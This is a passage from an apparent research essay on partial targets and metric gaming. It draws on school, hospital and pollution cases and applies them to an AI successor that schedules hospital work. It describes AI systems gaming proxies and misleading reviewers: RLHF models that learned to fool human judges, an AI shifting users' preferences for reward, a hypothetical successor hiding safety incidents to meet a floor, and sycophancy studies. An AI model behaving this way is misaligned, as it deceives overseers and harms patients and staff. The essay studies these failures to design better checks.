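It is also unclear how far the gains in maths and reading reflected broader learning. Scores on a state exam that played no part in Chicago's policy kept rising but did not jump when the policy began. On the Iowa maths test, pupils improved by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills and by 1.7 points on more complex ones. In reading, they improved most on the last questions, which suggests that they were trying harder to finish. Jacob attributes the gains mainly to effort and to skills specific to the test. Because the whole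 district adopted the policy at once, he could not compare Chicago schools with and without it.

### Readmissions and observation stays in US hospitals

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, announced in 2010, penalizes US hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. It cuts their payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The penalties started in October 2012, and the program first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

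The rule doesn't count patients whom a hospital keeps "under observation" instead of admitting, often on the same ward with the same staff. An observation stay is neither an admission nor a readmission, so a hospital could improve its readmission rate by classifying returning patients as under observation.

In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (2022), Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues used records of 8.9 million hospital stays to test how much this mattered. They compared the three penalised conditions with conditions the programme did not cover, from before the announcement to the penalty period.

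| Change in 30-day readmission rate (percentage points) | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only full admissions | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Counting observation stays too | −0.66 | −0.76 | 0.10 |

When observation stays are counted as readmissions, more than half of the improvement disappears, and the penalised conditions do no better than the others. Hospitals exempt from the programme also reduced readmissions more than hospitals subject to it, whether or not observation stays are counted.

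The penalties may not have caused the relabelling, even though it looks like boundary gaming. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlaps with Sabbatini's, found that observation stays grew from 2.2 to 4.0 percent of hospital stays for the penalised conditions and from 4.2 to 5.8 percent for comparable ones. Hospitals trying to avoid the penalty would have had reason to relabel stays for the penalised conditions much faster than for the others. They would also have lost money, because relabelling a stay can cut the payment for it by more than 75 percent.

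Wright and colleagues suspect that hospitals were avoiding auditors, who were reclaiming payments for short admissions they thought hospitals should have billed as observation. The auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in the 2013 financial year, while readmission penalties totaled $521 million in 2022. Changes in medical care may also have contributed.

If a hospital relabelled patients with every condition to avoid the penalty, there would be no gap between the two groups. Wright and colleagues answer that readmissions fell noticeably less for the other conditions, which would fit with hospitals focusing on the penalised ones. But in Sabbatini and colleagues' data that difference is small, and it disappears when observation stays are counted, so the comparison of payments and penalties is the better argument.

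*The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* raises a more serious worry, that hospitals might have turned away patients who needed to come back and that some of them might have died. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia, though they fell for heart attacks. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that the rises had begun before the programme was announced and did not speed up at the announcement or when the penalties started. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on deaths, but the programme could still have contributed if deaths would otherwise have levelled off.

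Relabelling stays as observation stays was probably harmless in many cases. *Multiyear Rehospitalization Rates and Hospital Outcomes in an Integrated Health Care System* reports that observation stays rose from 9.4 to 20.4 percent of hospital stays in one health system between 2010 and 2017, while unadjusted outcomes, including deaths after discharge, barely changed.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

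In 2000 the English government set a maximum waiting time for non-emergency hospital treatment. The limit began at 18 months and fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Critics called the policy "targets and terror" and expected hospitals to neglect anything the targets didn't cover.

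*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt its target regime. The targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales instead, and Propper and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work also found shorter waits.

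Propper and colleagues then checked whether the targets had caused harm elsewhere. Hospitals did not treat fewer emergency patients or send patients home sooner. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 percent. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7 percent, and deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 points, from an average of about 16 percent. Deaths among emergency patients as a whole did not change significantly. The share of urgent patients treated within two weeks fell relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy, so the targets may not have caused the fall.

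Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals. For each extra percentage point of patients whose wait was about to breach the target, a hospital suspended about 2 percent more patients from its waiting list and removed about 2.5 percent more. Suspending patients stopped the clock on their wait, and removing them took them out of the count. Propper and colleagues conclude that this was either better management of the lists or too small to affect patients' health overall. But their measures of quality cover only patients the hospitals treated. They acknowledge that suspended patients waited longer, that removed patients may never have had hospital treatment, and that these measures would not show either harm.

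Another English target, which required emergency departments to treat patients within four hours, did move costs, apparently to good effect. According to an abstract quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), the policy cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes but distorted medical decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them for costly inpatient care. Deaths fell by 14 percent, probably because of the shorter waits rather than the additional admissions. The hospitals had moved a cost onto their own budgets, but many health ministers would have accepted that in exchange for fewer deaths if they had known in advance.

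### Why England looked different

Extra money is one possible reason. The English government raised health spending while it tightened the targets, so hospitals could treat more people without taking staff from other work. The results held after adjusting for each country's resources, but Propper and colleagues still think reorganising services is easier when money is plentiful. Teachers and pupils in Chicago may also have been able to work harder, which would explain why science scores rose along with maths. A regulated plant had fewer spare resources, because cleaning exhaust uses energy and creates waste that costs money to dispose of.

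The outcomes in England also conflicted less with each other. Patients who wait less may arrive in better health, so meeting the target could improve some of the outcomes it left out. A scrubber, by contrast, removes pollution from the air by putting it into water. Whether cutting air pollution adds to water pollution depends on the technology a plant chooses. *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution?* (2019) found that plants adopting methods that prevent pollution at the source reduced toxic releases to air and water equally, although they treated and recycled more waste relative to what they released. In China, too, firms that cut pollution within the production process shifted less of it into water.

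Professional norms are harder to assess. Propper and colleagues suggest that most people in the health service already saw long waits as a problem, so the targets gave them a shared mission and led them to work harder. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Chicago's teachers presumably cared about their pupils too, but schools there still moved children out of the tested group.

Some of the difference may come from where researchers looked. Studies that averaged over whole counties missed the shift into water, and the readmissions programme looked more successful before anyone counted observation stays. In England, Propper and colleagues found little harm. Their result is more credible because they searched more widely than most, but nobody followed the patients who left the lists, so they could have missed some harm.

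The four cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most. They also can't be used to estimate how often partial targets shift harm elsewhere, because researchers tend to study rules they already suspect of causing such shifts. But the cases are evidence against the claim that a partial target always damages whatever it leaves out.

### What carries over to AI successors

The most transferable lesson is that results depend on who gets counted. Chicago's schools moved weak pupils into special education, English hospitals took patients off their lists, and American hospitals reclassified admissions, whatever their reasons. An AI scheduler could do the same without breaching any safety floor. If it postpones operations on frail patients indefinitely, the number of recorded safety incidents may stay the same because those patients never reach the operating theatre. The hospital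 can guard against this by tracking everyone referred for treatment, including people the system has deferred, reclassified or sent elsewhere.

A comparison group matters as much as the choice of metric. Readmissions fell even at hospitals that faced no penalty, so a before-and-after check would have credited the programme with a decline that was happening anyway. For comparison, a hospital group could install an AI successor at some sites and keep the old software at others. But, as with Gibson's sister plants, harm could move between sites. If the successor sends difficult patients to the sites with the old software, those sites will look worse and the successor will look better than it is.

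The sizes of these effects probably don't apply to an AI successor, because the rules put new pressure on existing organisations, while a successor changes who makes the decisions. Depending on its aims, it might shift much less harm than Chicago's schools did, or far more.

England's reassuring result is the least safe to apply to an AI. It may have depended on staff who wanted shorter waits but would not harm other patients to get them, and a hospital cannot assume that an AI will show the same restraint. Doctors and nurses working alongside the AI might still restrain it if they can see what it is doing and have the power to object. People also took time to adapt to these rules. Most of the cut in air emissions came in the second year of regulation, and Chicago's test gains grew over four years. An AI that can quickly compare thousands of schedules may find the gaps in a set of floors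 much sooner, leaving less time for anyone to notice the losses and add a floor.

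## How costs pass through endorsement, and which approval rules catch them

Where no floor applies, the endorser is the only check on a successor. Most evidence on how approval fails comes from people who use chatbots or rate the output of language models, so we can only infer that it applies to a hospital board.

### Who approves, and on what terms

The endorser could be the predecessor, its overseers, the people affected or an idealised version of any of them. Old scheduling software can't judge anything, and an older AI model can give way under pressure, as it did in the experiments on clinical decisions. The hospital's board has the authority to decide but doesn't work the shifts. Nurses know how a shorter break affects them, but not which patients would go untreated if they kept the longer one.

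An idealised board, with all the facts and plenty of time, would weigh both, but nobody can ask it, so someone has to guess its answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. Better information corrects mistakes, such as underestimating how much rest the night staff will lose, but it doesn't settle whose view should count if the board's values change, for example if years of working with the successor lead it to care more about throughput.

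Approval also depends on what the endorsers see, what they compare the successor with, and when they decide. In the budget example, the balanced successor with two floors has a total score of 18, which looks bad next to the old software's 20 but good next to the throughput-only successor's 17.07. Before installation, the board has only forecasts. A year later it will have records, but the hospital may no longer be able to run the old software.

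### Losses too small to notice

Suppose the balanced successor cuts staff rest from 5 to 1 in ten changes of 0.4 each. It keeps safety and access at 5 and puts everything it frees into treating patients. The reviewer objects only when a single change lowers rest by more than 0.5.

| Changes so far | Staff rest (D) | Patients treated (A) | Patients gained by the latest change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
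| 0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | | 20.00 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.37 | 0.37 | 19.97 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.69 | 0.32 | 19.89 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.40 | 0.20 | 19.40 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 6.58 | 0.17 | 19.18 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 7.00 | 0.07 | 18.00 |

The reviewer approves all ten changes, although together they take away eight times as much rest as the reviewer would accept at once. The benefit of the first change roughly makes up for the lost rest, but the last change takes away just as much rest for less than a fifth of that benefit. This could easily happen without the successor hiding anything, for example if someone retunes the system every month.

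A cap on the total loss would stop it, as long as the hospital measures the loss from a fixed starting point. If rest may fall by at most 0.5 from its level under the old software, the second change fails because it brings the total fall to 0.8.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar cap, although it limits how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, not how much anyone may lose. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences the person is expected to have with the AI and those expected under a baseline policy. The AI must satisfy two conditions:

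Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

The paper presents δ as a limit on the speed of change. As written, δ also limits the total distance from the baseline, because Δ(t) is the gap from the baseline and not from the previous step. Applied to staff rest with δ at 0.5, it would also block the second change. The paper presents B as a budget for total influence, which takes account of how long a loss lasts. Taken alone, B treats ten months with rest 0.5 below the baseline the same as one month with no rest, which might suit a hospital that expects short emergencies.

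A reviewer could also require every change to raise patients treated by at least half a point for each point of rest lost. The sixth change would then fail, and rest would stay at 3. This rule works even if the reviewer has forgotten the earlier changes, but it requires reliable figures for both the gain and the loss.

A cap on the average loss can miss a severe loss to a small group. If night nurses make up a tenth of the nursing staff, they could lose all 5 points of their rest while the average falls by only 0.5. Capping the sum of losses across several dimensions requires someone to decide how much overtime equals an hour of rest. Giving every dimension its own cap avoids that decision, but each cap is then just a floor with a non-inferiority margin. If the hospital resets the baseline whenever it replaces the system, each replacement can add another loss up to the cap.

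### Losses that arrive with gains

A successor can also combine a loss with an improvement that the board badly wants. Suppose better forecasting of which operations will overrun raises the hospital's budget from 100 to 160, and the successor offers this forecasting together with a schedule that removes all staff rest. With safety and access at 5, the hospital would treat 10.49 units of patients, for a total of 20.49. This is slightly above the old software's 20, so a board that judges the package as a whole approves it.

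The forecasting alone would have been much better. With rest still at 5, it would raise patients treated from 5 to 9.22 and the total to 24.22. Also removing all rest would add only 1.27 to patients treated and would lower the total by 3.73. A board that voted on the two parts separately would accept the forecasting and reject the cut to rest.

Flattery from a chatbot can work in a similar way, because the user gets poor advice with pleasant reassurance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read AI advice about a made-up conflict, and in the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Some participants got a sycophantic AI, which affirmed what the user had done, and the rest got one that did not.

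Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality in both experiments, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict was 28 percent lower in the made-up case and 10 percent lower in the real one. Some of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who had no say in the ratings. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI mentioned this person less often. A summary of a new rota that leaves out the night staff would similarly omit people the rota affects.

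Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user even against the facts. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer on 81.9 percent of questions, compared with 59.6 percent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 percent for the most agreeable one. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, the accuracy-first version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while the most agreeable version averaged 4.47.

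These ratings don't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and their instructions changed the AI's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so users may have disliked its tone. The most agreeable version was no more popular than the ordinary one. In a separate test with 198 people, the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the emails they wrote with it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that the effect of sycophancy on trust depends on the form the sycophancy takes. Still, flattery has caused enough trouble outside the laboratory that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of it in April 2025.

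The remedy for bundling is an itemised account of who gains and loses what from each part of a proposal. Environmental analysts do something similar with life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's emissions and resource use from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. The European Space Agency's *Life cycle assessment* (2012) gives the method's key aim as avoiding "burden shifting", in which reducing impacts at one stage causes larger increases elsewhere. The European Commission's *Life Cycle Assessment & the EF methods* explains that the method also covers many kinds of impact. An account like this would have listed the releases to water from Gibson's regulated plants next to the cuts in air pollution.

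For the hospital, the account would list the forecasting and the loss of rest separately, with figures for day nurses, night nurses and patients. This would show that the two had been bundled together, and it would also show when a cap on average losses hides the losses of the night nurses.

An account can include only what somebody thought to list. SCS Global Services, a certification company, reports that environmental groups have sharply criticised life-cycle assessments for covering too few impacts, even though the international standard requires a comprehensive set. Combining the entries into one score would also recreate the bundle. *Environmental management life cycle assessment*, a standard from the British standards body BSI, sets rules for such scores and addresses the limitations of the weights used in them. Some parts of a proposal can't be separated, for example if the forecasting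 works only when shifts are shorter. The board then has to judge the package as a whole, but it would at least know what the nurses are losing.

### Options that the successor chose

A board can only choose among the options it sees, even if each is described perfectly. Suppose the hospital again has a budget of 100, and the successor offers three schedules that all meet the floors, with staff rest at 0, 1 and 2 and totals of 17.07, 18 and 18.78. The board picks the last one and believes it has protected the nurses. It never sees the schedule that treats 6 units of patients, leaves rest at 3.74 and has a total of 19.74. A program that ranks schedules by patients treated and displays only the top few could produce this list without any intent to mislead.

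Offering a wider range of options helps only if people choose for good reasons. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

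The options people have already seen can also influence what they ask for later. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated choices don't prove an independent preference, because a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. A board that has seen only tight schedules may ask for a slightly looser one and never question the throughput target.

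One remedy is to give a veto to the people who would be worse off. If the nurses can reject all three schedules, the successor or its operators have to look for a fourth. How much this helps depends on what happens after a refusal. If the hospital goes back to the old software, the nurses can hold out for a rest score of 5. The veto then works like a floor, except that the nurses can trade some rest for higher pay. If the old software is gone and a refusal means a hurried, handwritten rota with rest at 1.5, the nurses will probably accept the schedule that offers 2. A successor that controls the options has less power when the hospital keeps a decent fallback.

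Giving too many parties a veto can cause the same deadlock as a rule that nobody may be made worse off. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find a similar problem within a single person. They consider an AI that can change what its user wants, and a rule that lets it act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the user might come to have. This rule protects each possible version of the user, but in some of their examples it prevents the AI from doing anything. If no action passes, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system.

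A veto also doesn't protect people who don't know they are losing something, such as a patient whose operation the successor keeps postponing. If the nurses decide by majority vote, the day staff can approve a rota that places the whole burden on the night staff. Separate vetoes for each group would prevent that but make deadlock more likely.

### A successor that knows more than its reviewers

Language models offer the best-documented case of approval rising without real improvement. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly or that a program predicts they would rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only more convincing. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about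 long passages and one to write programs.

The team paid 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge which of two answers was correct, with three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The team trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using ratings from the same kind of task and the other using general preferences from a public site that compares chatbots.

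| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate before training | Reviewers' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. In the first row, the reviewers did worse than chance after training, approving 65.1 percent of the wrong answers, up from 41.0 percent. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read. These models are old and weak by current standards, and reviewers with more time would have caught more errors. But rewarding approval was enough to produce this behavior, even though nobody had told either model to mislead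 anyone.

An AI may also give reviewers far more claims to check than a human colleague would. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, or 12 when limited to human speed and message length. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. People were also almost completely unable to notice when their partner was making things up, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or invented things. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

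Checking the facts wouldn't fully solve this. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims passed an accuracy threshold, and it still changed people's minds. A successor could similarly win approval by making many true statements about patients treated and none about rest. The same paper found that the chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it intended to persuade them, so a board could treat the successor's proposals as advocacy and ask someone else to argue the opposing case.

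The board could also collect its own measurements, for example by using building entry and exit records to work out how many hours staff rest. But Wen and colleagues' programming reviewers could run their own tests and still misjudged programs almost half the time. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers approximated their judgments by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This approximation matched reviewers' judgments almost as closely as those judgments matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. The model never saw the reviewers' own tests, but it learned to write faulty programs that passed them.

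Independent measurements are therefore most useful when they differ from anything in the successor's training. The hospital could keep some of its checks secret and change them from time to time. It could also check things the proposal doesn't mention, such as how many experienced nurses have asked to leave. Examining the inside of the model may not replace these checks. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had spotted deliberately planted deception almost perfectly in earlier work, and it did no better than chance on their models.

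### A successor that changes what people want

All these rules assume that the people who approve a change have fairly stable preferences. But philosophers and economists have long worried that people adapt what they want to what they can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* summarises Jon Elster's version, based on the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with poverty. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes his observation that people who have known little but misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than others. An AI that only follows their preferences could then preserve the injustice.

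Nurses who have worked under the new schedule for two years might stop complaining about short breaks, and new recruits will never have known anything else. Both groups could say in a survey that they are satisfied, although their rest score is still 1. But adaptation isn't always a mistake. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences formed this way are rational, and uses the person's own appraisal of the preference to tell the good ones from the bad. A nurse might discover that she likes fewer, longer shifts and be glad that she changed her mind. Her appraisal is less reliable if the successor has also influenced how she thinks about her work.

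An AI can have an incentive to cause such changes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates them at first, so the AI loses 100 points of reward the first time it shows them. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives the AI 100 points each time. If the interaction lasts at least three steps, the AI gets the most reward by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two sets of preferences, where a person who changes can't return to the original set. Given enough time, an AI that maximises ratings as they come in will have an incentive to change the person if the changed person would give higher average rewards than the original person ever could.

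Asking for approval at a different time doesn't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging an AI that can influence its user, four of which resemble rules a hospital might adopt.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The board before installation | The successor locks in views that the board might later have good reason to change |
| The board at each monthly review | The successor gains by making the board easier to please |
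| The board at the end of the contract | Objections from earlier boards count for nothing |
| An idealised board | Someone has to decide which values are the ideal ones |

*Constructive Alignment* relies on the person's final judgment. Its condition of reflective endorsement requires that people looking back, with the preferences they have by then, not be too dissatisfied compared with some readily available alternative. An AI could meet this condition by changing those preferences, so the paper combines it with the limits on influence as a safeguard. The hospital would similarly need some record of what the board and the nurses wanted before the successor arrived.

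### Approval that expires

If approval lapses after a set period, the board has to review the schedule again when it knows more and the effect of the successor's persuasion has faded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A cooling-off period before the first vote might therefore also help. But these participants spoke to the AI only briefly, while a successor would deal with the board throughout the year and could keep renewing its influence.

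People's judgments of an AI can also improve with experience. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI that seeks a relationship with its users appeals most in single interactions, which is when developers usually collect ratings. Users can grow to like more functional models over time.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a real-world reason to ask again later. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Some users sent messages the AI had written and later regretted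 it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could see only single conversations, so they couldn't tell how many other users felt regret after the chat ended.

Making approvals expire helps least when the successor has already changed what its approvers value. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking Bob again doesn't help once he has become a conspiracy theorist, because he will ask for more of the same. A board that has come to care only about throughput will likewise renew its approval every year. It would help to include some reviewers who don't work with the successor, and to require them to compare current rest levels with those under the old software.

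The length of the approval period matters too. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI that plans far ahead has more opportunities to benefit from changing people, while one that looks only at the next step may choose clickbait, which pleases users now but loses their trust later. If the successor's training rewards it for each renewal, a short approval period could encourage it to look good at every review and delay harm until afterward. A long period would give it more time to win over the board.

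For expiry to be a real option, the hospital must also be able to return to its old system. If it has cancelled the old software and retrained its staff, the board will be reluctant to let the approval lapse, whatever the records show. Keeping the old system working costs money, but without it the vote is close to a formality. Even with the old system available, going back would restore the old breaks but would not bring back nurses who had already resigned over the new ones.

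## How a protected metric can hold steady while the thing it measures gets worse

The hospital relies on metrics instead of endorsement for safety and fair access, and a metric can hold steady while the thing it measures gets worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget model leaves this possibility out, because the AI's objective in that model depends on the true level of every attribute it includes. But a real hospital can count only the incidents its staff record.

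### The cheapest way to meet a floor

A target rewards a successor for raising a metric, while a floor gives it no reason to do more than meet the minimum. If the successor could use its resources for something else, such as treating more patients, it will meet that minimum with as few resources as it can.

Suppose the old software's safety score of 5 combines 4 units of real safety with 1 unit gained by discouraging staff from reporting incidents they notice. A unit of real safety takes 3 units of resources, because it requires experienced nurses and spare time, and a unit of discouragement takes 1. These invented figures replace the squared budget of the earlier example.

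| System | Real safety | Discouraged reporting | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 4 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Successor, floor at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Successor, floor at 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the floor at 5, the successor removes all real safety and saves 8 units, while the score stays the same. Raising the floor to 6 only adds another unit of discouragement.

Incidents can go unreported without anyone threatening the nurses, because a search for the busiest schedule that passes the floor will tend to find shifts so full that staff have no time to fill in incident forms.

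The successor gives up all real safety only because each unit of discouragement takes the same effort as the last. Staff will probably report a death however busy they are, so hiding incidents should get harder as more are hidden. If the effort is instead half the square of the level of discouragement, the successor stops at 3 units and keeps 2 units of real safety.

Targets also give people a reason to inflate a score, but a sudden jump may make someone suspicious, while a score that stays at 5 looks like what the hospital asked for. The one advantage of a floor is that the successor has no reason to distort the score further once the score reaches the floor.

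AI developers have seen scores change independently of quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system whose reasoning was graded by an AI judge. A change to the system's instructions that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work, but it is worrying because the same change could have kept the system above a floor set at the old pass rate even if its reasoning had become much worse.

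### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can diverge from a goal. In the paper's basic model, a regulator sees only the metric and permits every state where the metric reaches a threshold, which is how a floor works.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Some schedules pass the safety floor only because error raised their scores. Suppose real safety among the candidates follows a normal distribution with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds random error with the same spread. Schedules that score exactly 5 then have an average real safety of 4.5, and the hospital would have to require a score of 6 to expect a real safety of 5. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly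 the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to predict the shortfall.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the world outside the range where people observed the metric and the goal moving together. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. This can happen even when a floor keeps the safety score at an ordinary level, because the rest of the schedule may be unusual. The hospital learned how incident counts relate to safety when it treated 5 units of patients, and the relationship may be different at 7. The old records contain no days at 7, so no adjustment based on them can correct for this.

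In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric without changing what normally produces it. Wards that answer call bells quickly might also have fewer accidents, because having enough staff helps with both. If the hospital sets a safety floor for response times, the successor can assign one person to answer bells and cut nurses everywhere else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, can learn to favour length. Training a language model to score well on it then produces longer answers that are no better.

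Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a safety floor based on incident reports can give a successor that optimizes only for throughput a reason to discourage reporting, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

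*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned against extrapolating from its results because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, so its experiments were unlikely to capture adversarial effects. Two years later, models trained by Wen and colleagues learned to write faulty programs that passed reviewers' tests. People may disagree about whether those models were manipulating anyone, but a hospital whose safety floor fails faces much the same harm either way.

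### Metrics that optimisation cannot exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Let J₁ be a policy's expected true reward and J₂ its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

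J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy hackable if it can rank one behavior above another that is better by the true measure, and unhackable otherwise. It gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

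This no longer holds when policies can be probabilistic. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but the second has the higher true reward, 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies with near-maximum proxy scores doesn't avoid the problem.

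However, a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite. A hospital that let its successor choose from twelve approved rotas might find a metric that never misranks them. But if the successor can adjust every shift by a minute, it has too many options for the hospital to find such a metric.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable under it even if training would almost never find any of the policies it misranks, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. Their proofs also assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

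Unhackability is not quite the right test for a floor, because a robot can pass a floor by tying the old score. Suppose the old robot cleaned all three rooms and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. A new robot that skips the kitchen gets the same proxy score of 2, so it passes, although its true reward falls from 3 to 2. The proxy is still unhackable, since it never gives the worse robot a higher score. A hackable proxy can also make a good floor. If the old robot cleaned only the attic and the proxy counts only the attic, every robot that passes is at least as good as the old one.

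The hospital needs a metric for which every schedule that keeps the old score also keeps the old level of real safety. This requires the hospital to know how low real safety could go at a score of 5, but the metric doesn't have to rank all schedules correctly.

### Evidence that the successor has not optimised

Wahi concludes that reliable improvement depends partly on evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. The hospital can get such evidence from other metrics or by examining safety directly. We can mostly only reason about how well either would work with an AI successor, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Manheim (2020) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable, so these checks can only limit it.

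A metric kept out of the successor's training must also not be used to select schedules. Suppose each unsafe schedule has a 5 percent chance of passing a hidden check by luck. If the vendor submits 20 unsafe schedules, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The hospital should therefore limit how many schedules the vendor can submit and retire a check after it has been used to reject several of them.

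The hospital can rotate its metrics, for example by checking two of ten each quarter. If the successor cannot predict which two, it has to keep all ten at the required level. The hospital has to measure the predecessor on all ten before switching it off, so that it has levels to compare against. Rotation does little against a trick that works on every metric at once. For example, if all ten depend on what nurses write down, a successor can improve all ten by leaving nurses no time to write.

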